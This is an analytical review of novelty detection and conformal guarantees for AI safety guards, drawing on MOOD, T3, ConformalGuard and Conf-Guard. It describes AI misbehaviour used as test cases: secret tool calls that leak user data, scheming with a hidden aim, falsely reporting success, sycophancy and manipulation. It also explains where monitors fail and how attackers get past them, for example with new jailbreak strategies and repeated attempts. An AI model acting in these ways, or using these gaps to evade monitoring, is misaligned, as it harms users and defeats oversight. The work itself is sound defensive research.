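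The objection also applies to ensembles. Their models disagree about which label is right, and this disagreement shrinks as familiar data accumulate, whether or not unfamiliar inputs have become rarer. In an experiment with a related method, which keeps a range of plausible settings for the classifier's last layer, detection got worse as the training set grew.

Developers can also give the classifier an extra label for inputs that fit none of its other labels. Li and colleagues trained one on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It recognised bottles and cans as foreign, since they resemble cups, but did not recognise hamsters and mice as foreign. A guard with a third label for unfamiliar messages would probably also miss any kind of unfamiliar message that its developers had not thought of.

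The best reply is that the language model underneath a guard already represents language, topic and format, and training it on two safety labels does not necessarily erase all of that. Li and colleagues accept that broad pre-training "softens the misspecification". In their image tests, detection improved sharply for models that had earlier been trained on the collection the foreign images came from. They call this an edge case, but it may be the normal case for a guard, whose language model was probably trained on some Swahili. Scale alone was not enough, though, since even the largest model they tested had more than 5% irreducible error on a difficult foreign collection.

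Safety training can still damage the features that help detect unfamiliar inputs. Ganguly and colleagues cite research in which pre-trained models often detected such inputs better than fine-tuned ones, because fine-tuning broke up the clusters that different kinds of text had formed. An engineer can avoid this problem by using features from a separate general-purpose model to compare new messages with the guard's training data. Ganguly and colleagues take their features from three text encoders.

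One could also reply that the operator does not need to know where an input came from. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) points out that the usual tests of novelty detectors ignore whether the monitored network gets the input right. If a guard judges Swahili correctly, a detector that fails to flag Swahili does no harm. This is a fair criticism of the tests, but the detector's misses in the dog experiment still matter. The classifier had no correct label for a dog, so whenever the detector treated a dog as familiar, it missed a classification error.

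Some poor results come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark that included one of the classifier's training classes among the images meant to be unlike its training data. Correcting this raised AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper treats this flaw as separate from Li and colleagues' objection, which also applies to benchmarks without such errors.

### When Mahalanobis distance works

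Results also vary widely between networks and between collections. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared nearly forty detection methods on images and found that none was always best. Even the advantage of Mahalanobis distance over ordinary distance can reverse. Li and colleagues, working with the features of one image classifier, gradually replaced the covariance matrix with one that treats all directions alike, and detection of a difficult foreign collection steadily improved.

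The formula suggests why, because it gives the most weight to directions in which the training data hardly vary. It divides the squared deviation along each of the cloud's own axes by the variance along that axis, then adds the results to get the squared Mahalanobis distance. In the two-dimensional example, a step along the vertical axis counts nine times as much as an equal step along the horizontal one. This weighting helps if inputs unlike the training data stand out in the low-variance directions, but hurts if those directions contain mostly noise.

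In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025; published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026), Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz examined 22 image models. The familiar data were ImageNet photos in 1,000 categories, and the foreign data were five other image collections. They set each threshold to accept 95% of familiar images and counted how many foreign images also got through. They also tested relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts a point's squared distance to the overall mean of the training data, so that variation common to all classes partly cancels out. The table shows four of the models.

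| Model | Foreign images accepted, Mahalanobis | Foreign images accepted, relative version |
|---|---|---|
| Large ViT, trained on a bigger ImageNet, then on the 1,000 categories | 25.3% | 26.9% |
| DINOv2, trained without labels | 33.8% | 41.4% |
| ViT, trained on the bigger ImageNet only | 53.2% | 39.8% |
| EVA-02, trained on the bigger ImageNet only | 56.5% | 36.7% |

Classification accuracy did not reliably predict these differences. The models in the last two rows are partial exceptions to the advice to use features from before fine-tuning. Neither was fine-tuned on the 1,000 categories, and plain Mahalanobis distance did badly on both. The relative version recovered much of the loss, so richer features may need a different distance. However, DINOv2 was not fine-tuned on the categories either, and it did better with the plain version.

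Two properties of the familiar data predicted much of the variation in how well models detected foreign images. One is local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which a point's near neighbours spread out. The other is how steeply the variance within classes falls from the widest direction to the narrowest. Janiak and colleagues multiplied the two, and models with a lower product tended to detect foreign images better. An engineer can compute the product from training data alone, so it is an easy way to compare networks before any foreign input arrives.

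The researchers also tried to improve the geometry of a given network's features. They divided each list of features z by a power of its length, z / ‖z‖^β, which preserves its direction. With β = 0 nothing changes, and with β = 1 every list has length one. Across 21 models, plain Mahalanobis distance accepted 40.4% of foreign images on average. Setting β to 1 lowered this to 37.6%, and using familiar data to choose β for each model lowered it to 37.2%. These gains are small compared with the gap between the best and worst networks.

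The product is also harder to use for this purpose. A low product is better when comparing networks, but the best β for a single network often lies near the point where the product is highest, so the selection rule looks for a local minimum or maximum. All the models in the study process images, and whether the product would also rank guard models is untested.

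## Unfamiliar is not the same as harmful

A novelty detector can be right that a message is unlike the training data without showing whether the message is harmful. There are four combinations to consider:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | An English request for a recipe. The guard passes it and the detector stays quiet. | An English request for help with a bomb. The guard flags it. |
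| **Unfamiliar** | A Swahili greeting. The detector flags it and the guard's verdict is unreliable. | A Swahili request for help with a bomb. The detector flags it and the guard's verdict is unreliable. |

Neither the guard nor the detector can reliably distinguish the Swahili greeting from the Swahili bomb request. If a company receives 1,000 Swahili messages and five are harmful, a detector that flags every message catches all five but raises 995 false alarms.

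### The MOOD benchmark

Testing a guard on unforeseen harm is hard because developers train commercial guards on vast amounts of safety data and soon train the next generation on any newly discovered failure. Feng and colleagues avoided both problems by training their own guards on a deliberately restricted set of 85,164 conversations. They took prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, and had a language model write replies at different levels of harmfulness. A second model scored the harm, and the researchers labeled each conversation safe or unsafe from these scores.

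They left seven kinds of failure out of the training set and used them as tests:

- **Jailbreaks**, such as a harmful request written in a simple letter-substitution cipher.
- **Missing tools**, where the assistant calls a tool that does not exist or reports success after an error.
- **Hidden tool calls**. In one example, a user asks whether 17 is prime, and the assistant emails the user's profile data to someone without mentioning it.
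- **Insecure code**, such as a web page that pastes user input straight into a database command.
- **Scheming**, where the assistant's written reasoning reveals a harmful aim and a plan to hide it.
- **Extreme sycophancy**, where the assistant flatters the user at the expense of the truth.
- **Controlling** replies, which subtly steer the user into harmful behaviour.

The scheming, sycophancy and controlling sets use the same kind of prompt as the training data, so only the replies are unfamiliar. In the other four sets, the prompts are unfamiliar too.

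To check whether the guard's training data contained any of the seven failures, Feng and colleagues asked a language model to look for each one in a sample of that data. The model found matches in 7.8% of conversations for controlling replies and in less than 3% for the other six failures. The researchers attribute most matches to the model's mistakes. Still, controlling replies may have been more foreseeable than the other failures, and the guard caught far more of them than of any other kind.

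Each method's threshold allows a 1% false positive rate on 2,160 familiar safe conversations, so about 22 conversations fix it. To combine a guard with a novelty detector, the researchers add the scores:

combined score = guard score + λ × novelty score

Feng and colleagues needed the weight λ because Mahalanobis distances were typically between 50 and 100, while the guard's scores were much smaller. They chose the largest λ that did not lower recall on familiar harmful conversations, which required no unfamiliar examples.

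Suppose λ is 0.1 and the threshold is 6. An ordinary English chat with a guard score of −3 and a distance of 55 gets a total of 2.5 and passes. A deceptive tool call with the same guard score and a distance of 95 gets 6.5, so the system flags it. An English threat with a guard score of 1 and a distance of 55 also gets 6.5. The operator cannot tell from the sum whether the guard found harm or the detector found something unfamiliar. To report unfamiliar inputs, a filter would have to pass on the guard score and the distance separately.

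### What the novelty detectors added

The table shows recall for guards built on Gemma 2 9B, a nine-billion-parameter language model from Google.

| Test set | Guard alone | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harm | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
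| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average without familiar harm | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report the average of all eight sets, which includes the familiar harm. The last row, calculated from their figures, averages only the seven unforeseen failures. Across those seven, the guard alone missed more than two thirds of cases, and adding the two detectors together raised recall by about eight points.

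An operator could get a similar gain by accepting more false alarms. At a 2% false positive rate, the guard alone averaged 44.1% over the eight sets, almost the same as the Mahalanobis combination at 1%. The detector added about one point at a 0.5% false positive rate and twelve at 2%.

The detectors hardly helped with deceptive tool calls. Perplexity averages over every token, so a few strange ones make little difference. In one example, a user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls the mortgage calculator it has been given. Very few of the tokens in that conversation are surprising. The *MOOD Bench Leaderboard* gives the Mahalanobis combination 17.4% on missing tools, where the paper gives 2.7%. The higher figure puts this combination slightly ahead of the version with perplexity overall (46.7% against 46.5%), but the gap is too small to rank them. Even at 17.4%, the Mahalanobis combination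 would miss about five in six of these deceptions.

Insecure code is a more surprising failure, because programming tasks should be unusual for a guard trained on general chat. Feng and colleagues suggest that a network's activations can lose distinctions that did not matter in training. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in image classifiers, which confused dogs with cats. In a larger guard examined by the MOOD researchers, familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. Mahalanobis distance brought the largest relative gains on failures far from that line, but recall on insecure code was still only 3.2%.

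The choice of features also mattered. The average was 44.8% with the guard's own activations at the last token of the conversation, but 39.4%, barely better than with no detector, with the same activations from the language model before safety training. This goes against the advice to use features from before fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues think safety training makes the last token a better summary of the conversation, because the guard bases its verdict on that token.

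An ensemble that took the highest score from five guards averaged 37.1%, slightly worse than one guard. The guards' scores were highly correlated, so combining them added little information.

### Larger guards and more varied training

In the paper's most striking comparison, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 guard with both detectors averaged 36.7%, while a 32-billion-parameter guard from the same family averaged 36.0% without them. This is a good result for anyone who has to run a filter on every message, but it did not hold for the Gemma models. The smallest Gemma guard averaged 34.8% with both detectors, while the largest averaged 40.4% without them.

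More varied training data might also make novelty detectors unnecessary. To test this for scheming, for example, Feng and colleagues trained six guards, each on the original data plus one of the other six failures, and counted a scheming conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. They then trained a single guard on all six failures. If variety itself helps a guard generalize, the single guard should catch more scheming conversations than the six separate guards combined.

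With Gemma 2 9B, it did much better on scheming (81.6% against 58.4%) and hidden tool calls (40.7% against 23.5%). It did worse on jailbreaks (61.2% against 68.6%) and about the same on most of the others. The comparison somewhat favours the six guards, because each was allowed its own 1% false alarm rate. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on varied data alone.

Their figures also allow a direct comparison with novelty detection. Guards trained on six of the seven failures caught 51.8% of the seventh on average, compared with 39.2% for the original guard with both detectors. Part of this gap exists because the two tool-call sets resemble each other. Without those two sets, the averages are 58.3% and 54.3%, and the lead comes mainly from scheming. The catch rate for insecure code stayed at 1.9%. Varied data was therefore at least as useful as novelty detection on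 this benchmark, but a developer can only collect examples of failures that someone has already thought of.

### The price in false alarms

The 1% false positive rate covers only familiar conversations. To test unfamiliar but harmless ones, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe test conversations into Swahili.

| Method | Average recall | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
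| Guard with perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard with Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Guard with Mahalanobis and perplexity | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| Guard with Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The Mahalanobis combination flagged nearly all the harmless Swahili but only 1.8% of the insecure code. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, distinguish four kinds of data that researchers call OOD, and warn that progress may hold for only some of them. Here, the method detected a change of language but missed almost all examples of a new kind of harm.

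Perplexity was much cheaper. It gave up 1.7 points of recall compared with Mahalanobis distance and flagged about a ninth as many Swahili conversations.

Suppose a company handles 100,000 harmless conversations, of which 2,000 are in Swahili. The Mahalanobis combination would flag 1,968 of the Swahili conversations and about 980 of the others, so two thirds of the false alarms would come from 2% of the conversations. After the repair with 20 examples, it would flag about 152 of the Swahili conversations.

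The distance formula probably explains why so few examples can make such a difference in a large training set. Suppose 10,000 familiar conversations have a variance of 1 along some direction, and Swahili conversations lie 50 standard deviations from the mean. Adding 20 Swahili conversations raises the variance along that direction to about 6. The distance of the next Swahili conversation then falls from 50 standard deviations to about 20.

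This repair takes little effort, and Feng and colleagues recommend that developers make it routine by checking each harmless input the detector flags and adding it to the training data. But someone who reads Swahili has to do the checking, and by then the first users will already have set off false alarms.

The repair could also make harmful Swahili requests harder to detect. The 20 examples are harmless, but they make the whole direction look more familiar, including for a Swahili bomb request. The system would then depend mostly on the guard to catch that request, and MOOD has no harmful Swahili conversations to test whether it can. The unchanged recall of 44.8% doesn't measure this, because none of the sets used to compute it is in Swahili.

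The guard's perfect record on harmless Swahili is therefore hard to interpret. The guard may be able to tell harmless Swahili from harmful Swahili, or it may pass almost anything in Swahili. The lack of false alarms hints at the second. At a 1% false positive rate, 500 safe English conversations should produce about five false alarms, and the chance of none is below 1%. Translation seems to have pushed the guard's scores towards "safe". If translation does the same to harmful conversations, the guard will miss more of them.

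### Modelling only safe text

*Trust the Typical*, which Ganguly and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses a novelty detector as the whole filter. Their system, T3, learns only from safe prompts and treats anything sufficiently unusual as harmful. For most tests, they used about 40,000 safe prompts from public collections, including Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant.

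Three encoders turn each prompt into a point, each in its own feature space. In each space, T3 draws a ball around every safe reference point, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour among the reference points. It also draws a ball around every new point, reaching to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other new points. It then asks four questions about each new prompt:

1. Does it lie inside any reference ball?
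2. How many reference balls contain it?
3. What share of the reference points lie inside its own ball?
4. Does its own ball contain any reference point at all?

The three encoders give twelve numbers per prompt. T3 fits a statistical model to the numbers from safe prompts and scores a new prompt by how poorly its numbers fit the model. Ganguly and colleagues tried two such models, a Gaussian mixture and a one-class support vector machine (SVM).

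In the reported tests, T3's threshold was set low enough to catch 95% of the harmful prompts. On OffensEval, a set of offensive posts, T3 with the SVM flagged 2.0% of safe prompts, compared with 51.7% for Perspective API, a commercial toxicity filter. On two sets of harmful requests, BeaverTails and XSTest, T3 flagged at least 78% of safe prompts with either model.

The results look stable across languages. On RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts in 14 languages, the SVM version had an AUROC between 0.977 and 0.982 in every language. DuoGuard, a multilingual guard, did better in German, French and Chinese but fell to 0.825 in Russian. On XSafety, a second benchmark that adds Arabic, the Gaussian version stayed between about 0.95 and 0.96.

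### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The studies behind T3's stable results and the many false alarms in MOOD measured different things, so their findings don't necessarily conflict. Feng and colleagues counted alarms on harmless Swahili. Ganguly and colleagues, who did not test Swahili, compared harmful prompts in each language with safe prompts from OpenAssistant, and list no separate set of harmless prompts for each language. If T3 flagged every German sentence, harmless or not, its German score could be just as high.

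A foreign language cannot be the whole explanation, because T3 did equally well on the English part of RTP-LX. But the harmful English prompts also came from a different dataset than the safe ones, and prompts from different datasets differ in length, style and topic. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) describes this problem in classifiers of malicious prompts, which can use features that only identify the dataset, such as the email formatting of messages from the Enron collection. The paper tests for such shortcuts by leaving one dataset out of training at a time and checking which features lose their predictive value.

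T3's results on specialised topics have the same weakness. It separated harmful prompts about code and human resources from general safe prompts almost perfectly, but a detector that flagged every question about either topic would do so too. That behaviour might suit a maths tutor that should answer only maths questions, but not a general assistant.

T3 did worse when the safe and harmful examples came from the same source. On OR-Bench, which supplies both toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous, it flagged 22% to 25% of the harmless prompts at the 95% setting, while Llama Guard 3 flagged 15%. On HH-RLHF, where the researchers treated the replies that people preferred as safe and the rejected ones as harmful, T3 did no better than chance. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this result to the data, because the "safe" replies include lists of profanities and often differ little from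 the rejected ones. The content of these tests is also harder to classify, so they do not isolate the effect of the source. In contrast, T3 reached an AUROC of 0.98 on 46 jailbreaks disguised as students' questions, although these also came from a different source than the safe prompts.

T3 also benefits from testing prompts in groups. The third and fourth questions depend on the other new prompts, and in the benchmarks each harmful prompt arrives with many similar ones. Because these neighbours are close, its ball is small and contains few safe reference points. If a single harmful prompt arrived among ordinary traffic, its ball would have to stretch to the k-th nearest ordinary prompt, and the reference prompts lie about as far away as the ordinary ones. On average, the ball would contain the same share of reference points as a harmless prompt's ball, however strange the prompt was, so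 those two questions would not help to detect it. When Ganguly and colleagues used only the first two questions, T3 flagged 21% to 35% of safe prompts at the 95% setting, compared with less than 2% when it used all four.

Different encoders could still explain part of the gap between the studies. One of T3's encoders, BGE-M3, is multilingual. If it places a Swahili greeting near its English translation, T3 would raise fewer false alarms than a detector that uses the activations of a guard trained on English. Encoders do affect the results. When the researchers repeated the toxicity tests with larger encoders, the false positive rate of the SVM version on OffensEval rose from 2% to about 40%. When Ganguly and colleagues applied Mahalanobis distance, which helped in MOOD, to a general encoder, its AUROC was below 0.5 on five of six sets of harmful requests, meaning it tended to rate those requests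 as more typical than the safe prompts.

T3's reported false positive rates may also understate the rates on real traffic, because its safe test prompts come from the same curated collections as its reference prompts. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) examined detectors that look for jailbreaks in a language model's internal signals. When they set thresholds to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, one of T3's sources, one detector flagged between 12% and 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model. Setting the threshold on real users' prompts instead controlled false alarms better, but it also revealed kinds of jailbreak that the detectors mostly missed.

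A fairer test of both systems would take harmless and harmful Swahili messages from the same source and mix them one at a time into ordinary traffic. It would show whether T3's encoders prevent the false alarms that MOOD found, and whether a guard that does not flag harmless Swahili messages can detect harmful ones.

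## Conformal guarantees and what they cover

Each 1% threshold in MOOD is an estimate based on about 22 conversations, so the false positive rate on the next batch of familiar conversations could easily differ from 1%. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, replaces this estimate with a proven bound. It works with any score, such as a guard's probability of "unsafe" or a novelty detector's distance, and requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed.

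### The conformal p-value

The engineer first collects n harmless messages that played no part in training the filter. These are the calibration set. The filter scores them, and for a new message with score s, the engineer computes

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1)

If two of 99 calibration messages score at least as high as the new one, p is 3/100, or 0.03. The filter flags the message if p is at most a level α chosen in advance, such as 0.01.

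The bound comes from a simple argument about ranks. Suppose the new message is also harmless and the 100 messages are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them was equally likely. If no scores are tied, the new message is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. Its p-value is 0.03 or less only if it has one of the three highest scores, and the probability of that is 3/100. In general,

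P(p ≤ α, given that the message is harmless) ≤ α

Ties do not break the bound. The formula counts equal scores as if they were higher, which can only raise p.

The 1 in the numerator counts the new message itself, so p can never fall below 1/(n + 1). With 50 calibration messages, the smallest possible p is 1/51, or about 0.02. The filter then cannot flag any message at the 1% level, however extreme the score, and it satisfies the bound only because it flags nothing. Flagging at the 1% level requires at least 99 calibration messages, and with exactly 99 the filter flags only messages that score higher than all of them.

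Conformal calibration bounds the false positive rate even if the score is worthless, but recall depends on the score. At a 1% bound, a filter that assigned scores at random would flag 1% of harmless messages and 1% of harmful ones.

### An average over calibration sets and messages

The conformal bound limits the false positive rate averaged over possible calibration sets as well as new messages. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, warn that a company has only one calibration set, which may be unlucky. With 99 calibration messages and a 1% level, the threshold is the highest calibration score. The probability that none of the 99 scores falls in the top 2% of the harmless distribution is 0.98^99, or 13.5%, so about one company in seven would have a false positive rate above 2% until it recalibrated. Bates and colleagues also construct a stricter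 p-value whose bound holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%, but it sometimes detects fewer outliers.

The bound is also an average over messages. Suppose the filter flags 0.5% of the harmless English messages, which make up 98% of harmless traffic, and 25% of the harmless Swahili messages, which make up the other 2%. The overall rate is

0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 25% = 0.99%

Out of 100,000 harmless messages, the filter flags 490 of the 98,000 in English and 500 of the 2,000 in Swahili. A harmless message in Swahili is therefore 50 times as likely to be flagged as one in English, but the company has still kept its promise of 1% because the false alarm rate across all messages is 0.99%.

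A representative calibration set does not prevent this. Suppose 2% of the calibration messages are in Swahili and all of them lie farther from the training data than any English message. The 1% threshold then falls in the middle of the Swahili scores, so the filter flags half of the Swahili messages and none of the English ones.

The company might want a guarantee for each individual message. Researchers have studied such guarantees mainly for prediction sets, another common output of conformal methods, which list the labels that remain plausible for an input. Conformal coverage is the guaranteed rate at which these sets contain the right label. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) explains that no useful method can guarantee coverage for every possible input without assumptions about the data. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control*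 (2025) restates the result, adding that when inputs vary continuously, any method with this assumption-free guarantee must produce trivial sets. For a guard, the trivial set is "safe or unsafe", which amounts to abstaining every time. This is because the calibration set almost never contains the exact message being checked, so it cannot be used to rule out that the message is an exception.

A group can have its own guarantee if someone defines the group in advance and calibrates on it separately. But the company would need 99 harmless Swahili messages before it could flag any Swahili message at the 1% level. With 20, the number that repaired the detector in MOOD, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or almost 5%. Groups with little training data are likely to have little calibration data too.

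### Bounding false alarms in an email filter

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, applied the p-value to filters for phishing and spam. They calibrated on 2,000 legitimate emails and tested on 7,991 others, about half of them harmful. The p-value determines what happens to an email:

- **Above 0.10:** the system clears it.
- **Above 0.01 and up to 0.10:** an analyst reviews it.
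- **Above 0.005 and up to 0.01:** a specialist handles it.
- **0.005 or below:** the system blocks it, in a way that staff can reverse.

Each bound covers one tier and all stricter tiers combined. The system should place at most 10% of legitimate emails outside the first tier and block at most 0.5%.

The 10% bound is loose for a review queue. Bista and colleagues give the example of a security team that processes 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing. In their test of BERT, a small language model they had fine-tuned on emails, 9.7% of legitimate emails had a p-value of 0.10 or less. At that rate, the team would have to review about 4,800 legitimate emails a day.

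The table compares conformal calibration with an ordinary threshold that the researchers chose using separate validation emails. Both had a target false positive rate of 1%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, two general language models, had no special training and were prompted for the probability that an email was phishing.

| Scorer | Distinct scores | False positives, ordinary | False positives, conformal | Recall, ordinary | Recall, conformal |
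|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

Claude's ordinary threshold missed the target by a factor of four, which is unlikely to be chance with 1,705 legitimate emails in the validation set. The cause is probably the small number of distinct scores. If many legitimate emails share the threshold score, a filter that flags everything at or above it flags them all. The conformal formula counts these ties against flagging, so the threshold moves up to the next score. Temperature scaling made no difference for either prompted model because it cannot separate emails with equal scores.

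For Claude, the trade-off looks good when harmful emails are rare. If 2% of 10,000 emails are harmful, conformal calibration prevents about 310 false alarms but misses about 13 more harmful emails. GPT-4o loses so much recall that Bista and colleagues would reject it as a scorer at this level.

They also tried to get finer scores from GPT-4o by sampling its answers with some randomness and averaging three runs per email. The number of distinct scores rose from 33 for a single run to 105, and recall under conformal calibration rose from 28.5% to 73.2%, while false positives stayed at 0.5%. Breaking ties at random raised recall to 80.0%, but 17.2% of the decisions then depended on the random draw, so two identical emails could be put in different tiers.

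In all these results, the calibration and test emails came from the same mix of sources. Bista and colleagues then calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company, and tested it on legitimate emails from the SpamAssassin collection. The false positive rate was 2.1%, twice the target, compared with 1.1% when both sets came from SpamAssassin. GPT-4o's rate reached 1.7% when it was calibrated on SpamAssassin and tested on Enron, while Claude's stayed below 1% in both directions.

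Their bound for such cases is α + ε, where ε is the total variation distance between the old and new legitimate emails, which is 0 if their distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. This bound may be too loose to be informative, since a simple classifier could identify an email's source from its text with 97.7% accuracy, which suggests a distance close to 1. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) shows that the damage can still be small, because only the distance between the *scores* matters. Emails from two sources can differ greatly in vocabulary and still get similar scores from BERT.

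In MOOD, by contrast, the combination with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of harmless Swahili conversations at a threshold meant to flag 1%. The distance between the English and Swahili score distributions must therefore have been at least 0.97, which is too large for any useful bound.

Bista and colleagues note that the confirmed-legitimate emails companies collect for calibration are not a random sample, because the system itself cleared some of them. Cleared emails tend to have low scores, so a threshold based on them would be too low, and the filter would raise more false alarms than the bound allows.

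### Bounding missed attacks in a conversation

A bound on false alarms does not limit how many attacks get through. To limit missed attacks, *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) calibrates on attacks instead of harmless messages. The system is designed to detect jailbreaks that unfold over several turns. After each turn, it computes a score, with low values indicating danger, and halts the conversation if the score is at or below a threshold λ. In the main version, the system checks each reply before the user sees it.

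Each calibration example is a malicious conversation with a label that marks the first jailbroken reply. The developer chooses a target γ, such as 95%, and the lowest λ for which

(attacks halted in time) / n ≥ γ × (n + 1) / n

With 60 calibration attacks and a target γ of 95%, the system has to halt at least 58 of the attacks before the user sees a jailbroken reply. If the next attack is exchangeable with the calibration attacks, then by the theorem the system will halt it in time with probability at least γ, so the attack success rate is at most 1 − γ. With fewer than 19 calibration attacks, no finite threshold meets the 95% target, and the system keeps the guarantee only by halting every conversation at the start.

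One of the scores is the negative logarithm of an existing guard's jailbreak probability. Another is a nearest-neighbour novelty score, based on the average distance between the latest reply's embedding and the five closest embeddings of harmless replies. Large distances lower this score. The system can add the two scores, halt when either crosses its own threshold, or halt only when both do.

In most of the tests, one language model played the attacker and another replied. The attacker could use 13 known strategies, such as starting with innocent questions and escalating. Human testers wrote other attacks. The researchers found no violation of the guarantee in any of 78 combinations of dataset, guard and setting.

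The guarantee would hold even for a poor score, so the more informative test is how many attacks succeed when the system halts 5% of harmless conversations. The table compares Conf-Guard with the best single guard on each set of attacks. The researchers prompted the "compliant" chatbots to put obedience before safety.

| Attacks | Best guard alone | Conf-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, normal chatbot | 31.4% | 19.8% |
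| Human-written, compliant chatbot | 56.2% | 47.2% |
| Written by Gemini, normal chatbot | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| Written by Gemini, compliant chatbot | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| Written by GPT-4.1, normal chatbot | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Written by GPT-4.1, compliant chatbot | 3.8% | 3.4% |

The improvement is large only for human-written attacks, where the margins of error are about ten points. It may also reflect how the researchers built the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the replies to the human attacks, while the harmless conversations came from WildChat, a separate collection of real chats. The novelty score could have detected differences between the collections, and T3's tests had the same weakness.

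Conf-Guard, with WildGuard as its underlying guard, let 19% of the human-written attacks on the compliant chatbot succeed even when it halted 15% of harmless conversations. To guarantee that this system stops 95% of these attacks, a developer would have to let it halt even more harmless conversations.

The theorem also assumes that conversations with attackers are exchangeable. Zhang and colleagues defend this assumption with an example in which a developer draws attackers at random from a fixed pool and asks each to do their best. The attackers may adapt within a conversation, since only whole conversations have to be exchangeable. A developer could follow this procedure by hiring testing teams at random.

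Real attackers, however, do not come from the developer's pool. They can publish a method that works, and others will copy it. The 5% bound also applies only to a single conversation, and attackers can open new ones to try again. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and attempts are independent, ten attempts give about a 40% chance that at least one succeeds.

Zhang and colleagues tested a mild version of the problem by calibrating on ten of 13 attack strategies and attacking with the other three. The guarantee held for most guards but sometimes failed, as with Llama Prompt Guard 2. All 13 strategies were already public, so a new one could cause worse failures.

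### What each method must know about a shift

Conformal guarantees for language models' own answers can also fail under distribution shift. Conformal factuality methods use a calibrated threshold to remove doubtful claims from an answer, so that what remains is correct at a chosen rate. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that the guarantee frequently failed on all three datasets when the calibration data came from another distribution and Llama 3.2 (3B) scored the claims. Some scoring methods had appeared robust with a different model, so a developer cannot assume that robustness with one model will carry over to another.

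Statisticians have developed several ways to restore a guarantee after a shift. Each requires some knowledge about the new inputs.

*Weighted* methods need to know how much more common each kind of input has become. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give every calibration example a weight w, its probability in the new data divided by its probability in the old. The same idea gives a weighted p-value:

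p = (w(new) + sum of w for calibration examples scoring at least as high) / (w(new) + sum of all calibration w)

Suppose 20 of 1,000 harmless calibration messages are in Swahili and the rest are in English, but Swahili now makes up 20% of harmless traffic and nothing else has changed. Each Swahili message gets a weight of 10 and each English one about 0.82. The smallest possible p-value for a new Swahili message is 10/1,010, just under 1%. If the calibration set had contained only one Swahili message, its weight would be 200 and the smallest p-value would be 200/1,200, or 17%, so the filter could never flag a Swahili message at the 1% level. If it had contained none, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero.

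Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of noise from aircraft wings, with a target coverage of 90%. After an artificial shift, ordinary conformal prediction achieved 82.2%, and weighting with the true ratios raised this to 90.8%. Weights estimated by a classifier trained to separate old inputs from new ones worked about as well, at 91.0%. But the data had only five features, and the classifier needed a large sample of the new inputs. Text is far more complex, and no such sample exists when the first Swahili message arrives.

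Weighting also assumes that the chance of harm for a given message has not changed, and that the new distribution does not depend on the calibration data. An attacker who probes the filter until something passes violates the second assumption, because the calibration data determine what passes. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) calls this kind of dependence feedback covariate shift.

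Barber and colleagues avoid the need for exact ratios by fixing the weights in advance, for example by giving recent examples more weight. For independent examples, the coverage lost is at most

Σ w_i × 2d_i / (1 + Σ w_i)

where d_i is the total variation distance between the distributions of calibration example i and the new input. This works well if traffic drifts slowly and the latest examples resemble the next one. It doesn't help with the first message in a new language, which is far from every example. *Localised* methods, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also covers, give more weight to calibration examples close to the new input, but where data are thin there are few or none to use.

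*Adaptive* methods need no advance knowledge of the shift, but they do need the correct answer after every prediction. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the level after each one:

next level = current level + η × (target error rate − error)

The error is 1 if the last prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right, and η is a small step size. With a 1% target and a step size of 0.005, one false alarm lowers the level by 0.00495 and each correctly passed message raises it by 0.00005, so it takes 99 correct passes to undo one false alarm.

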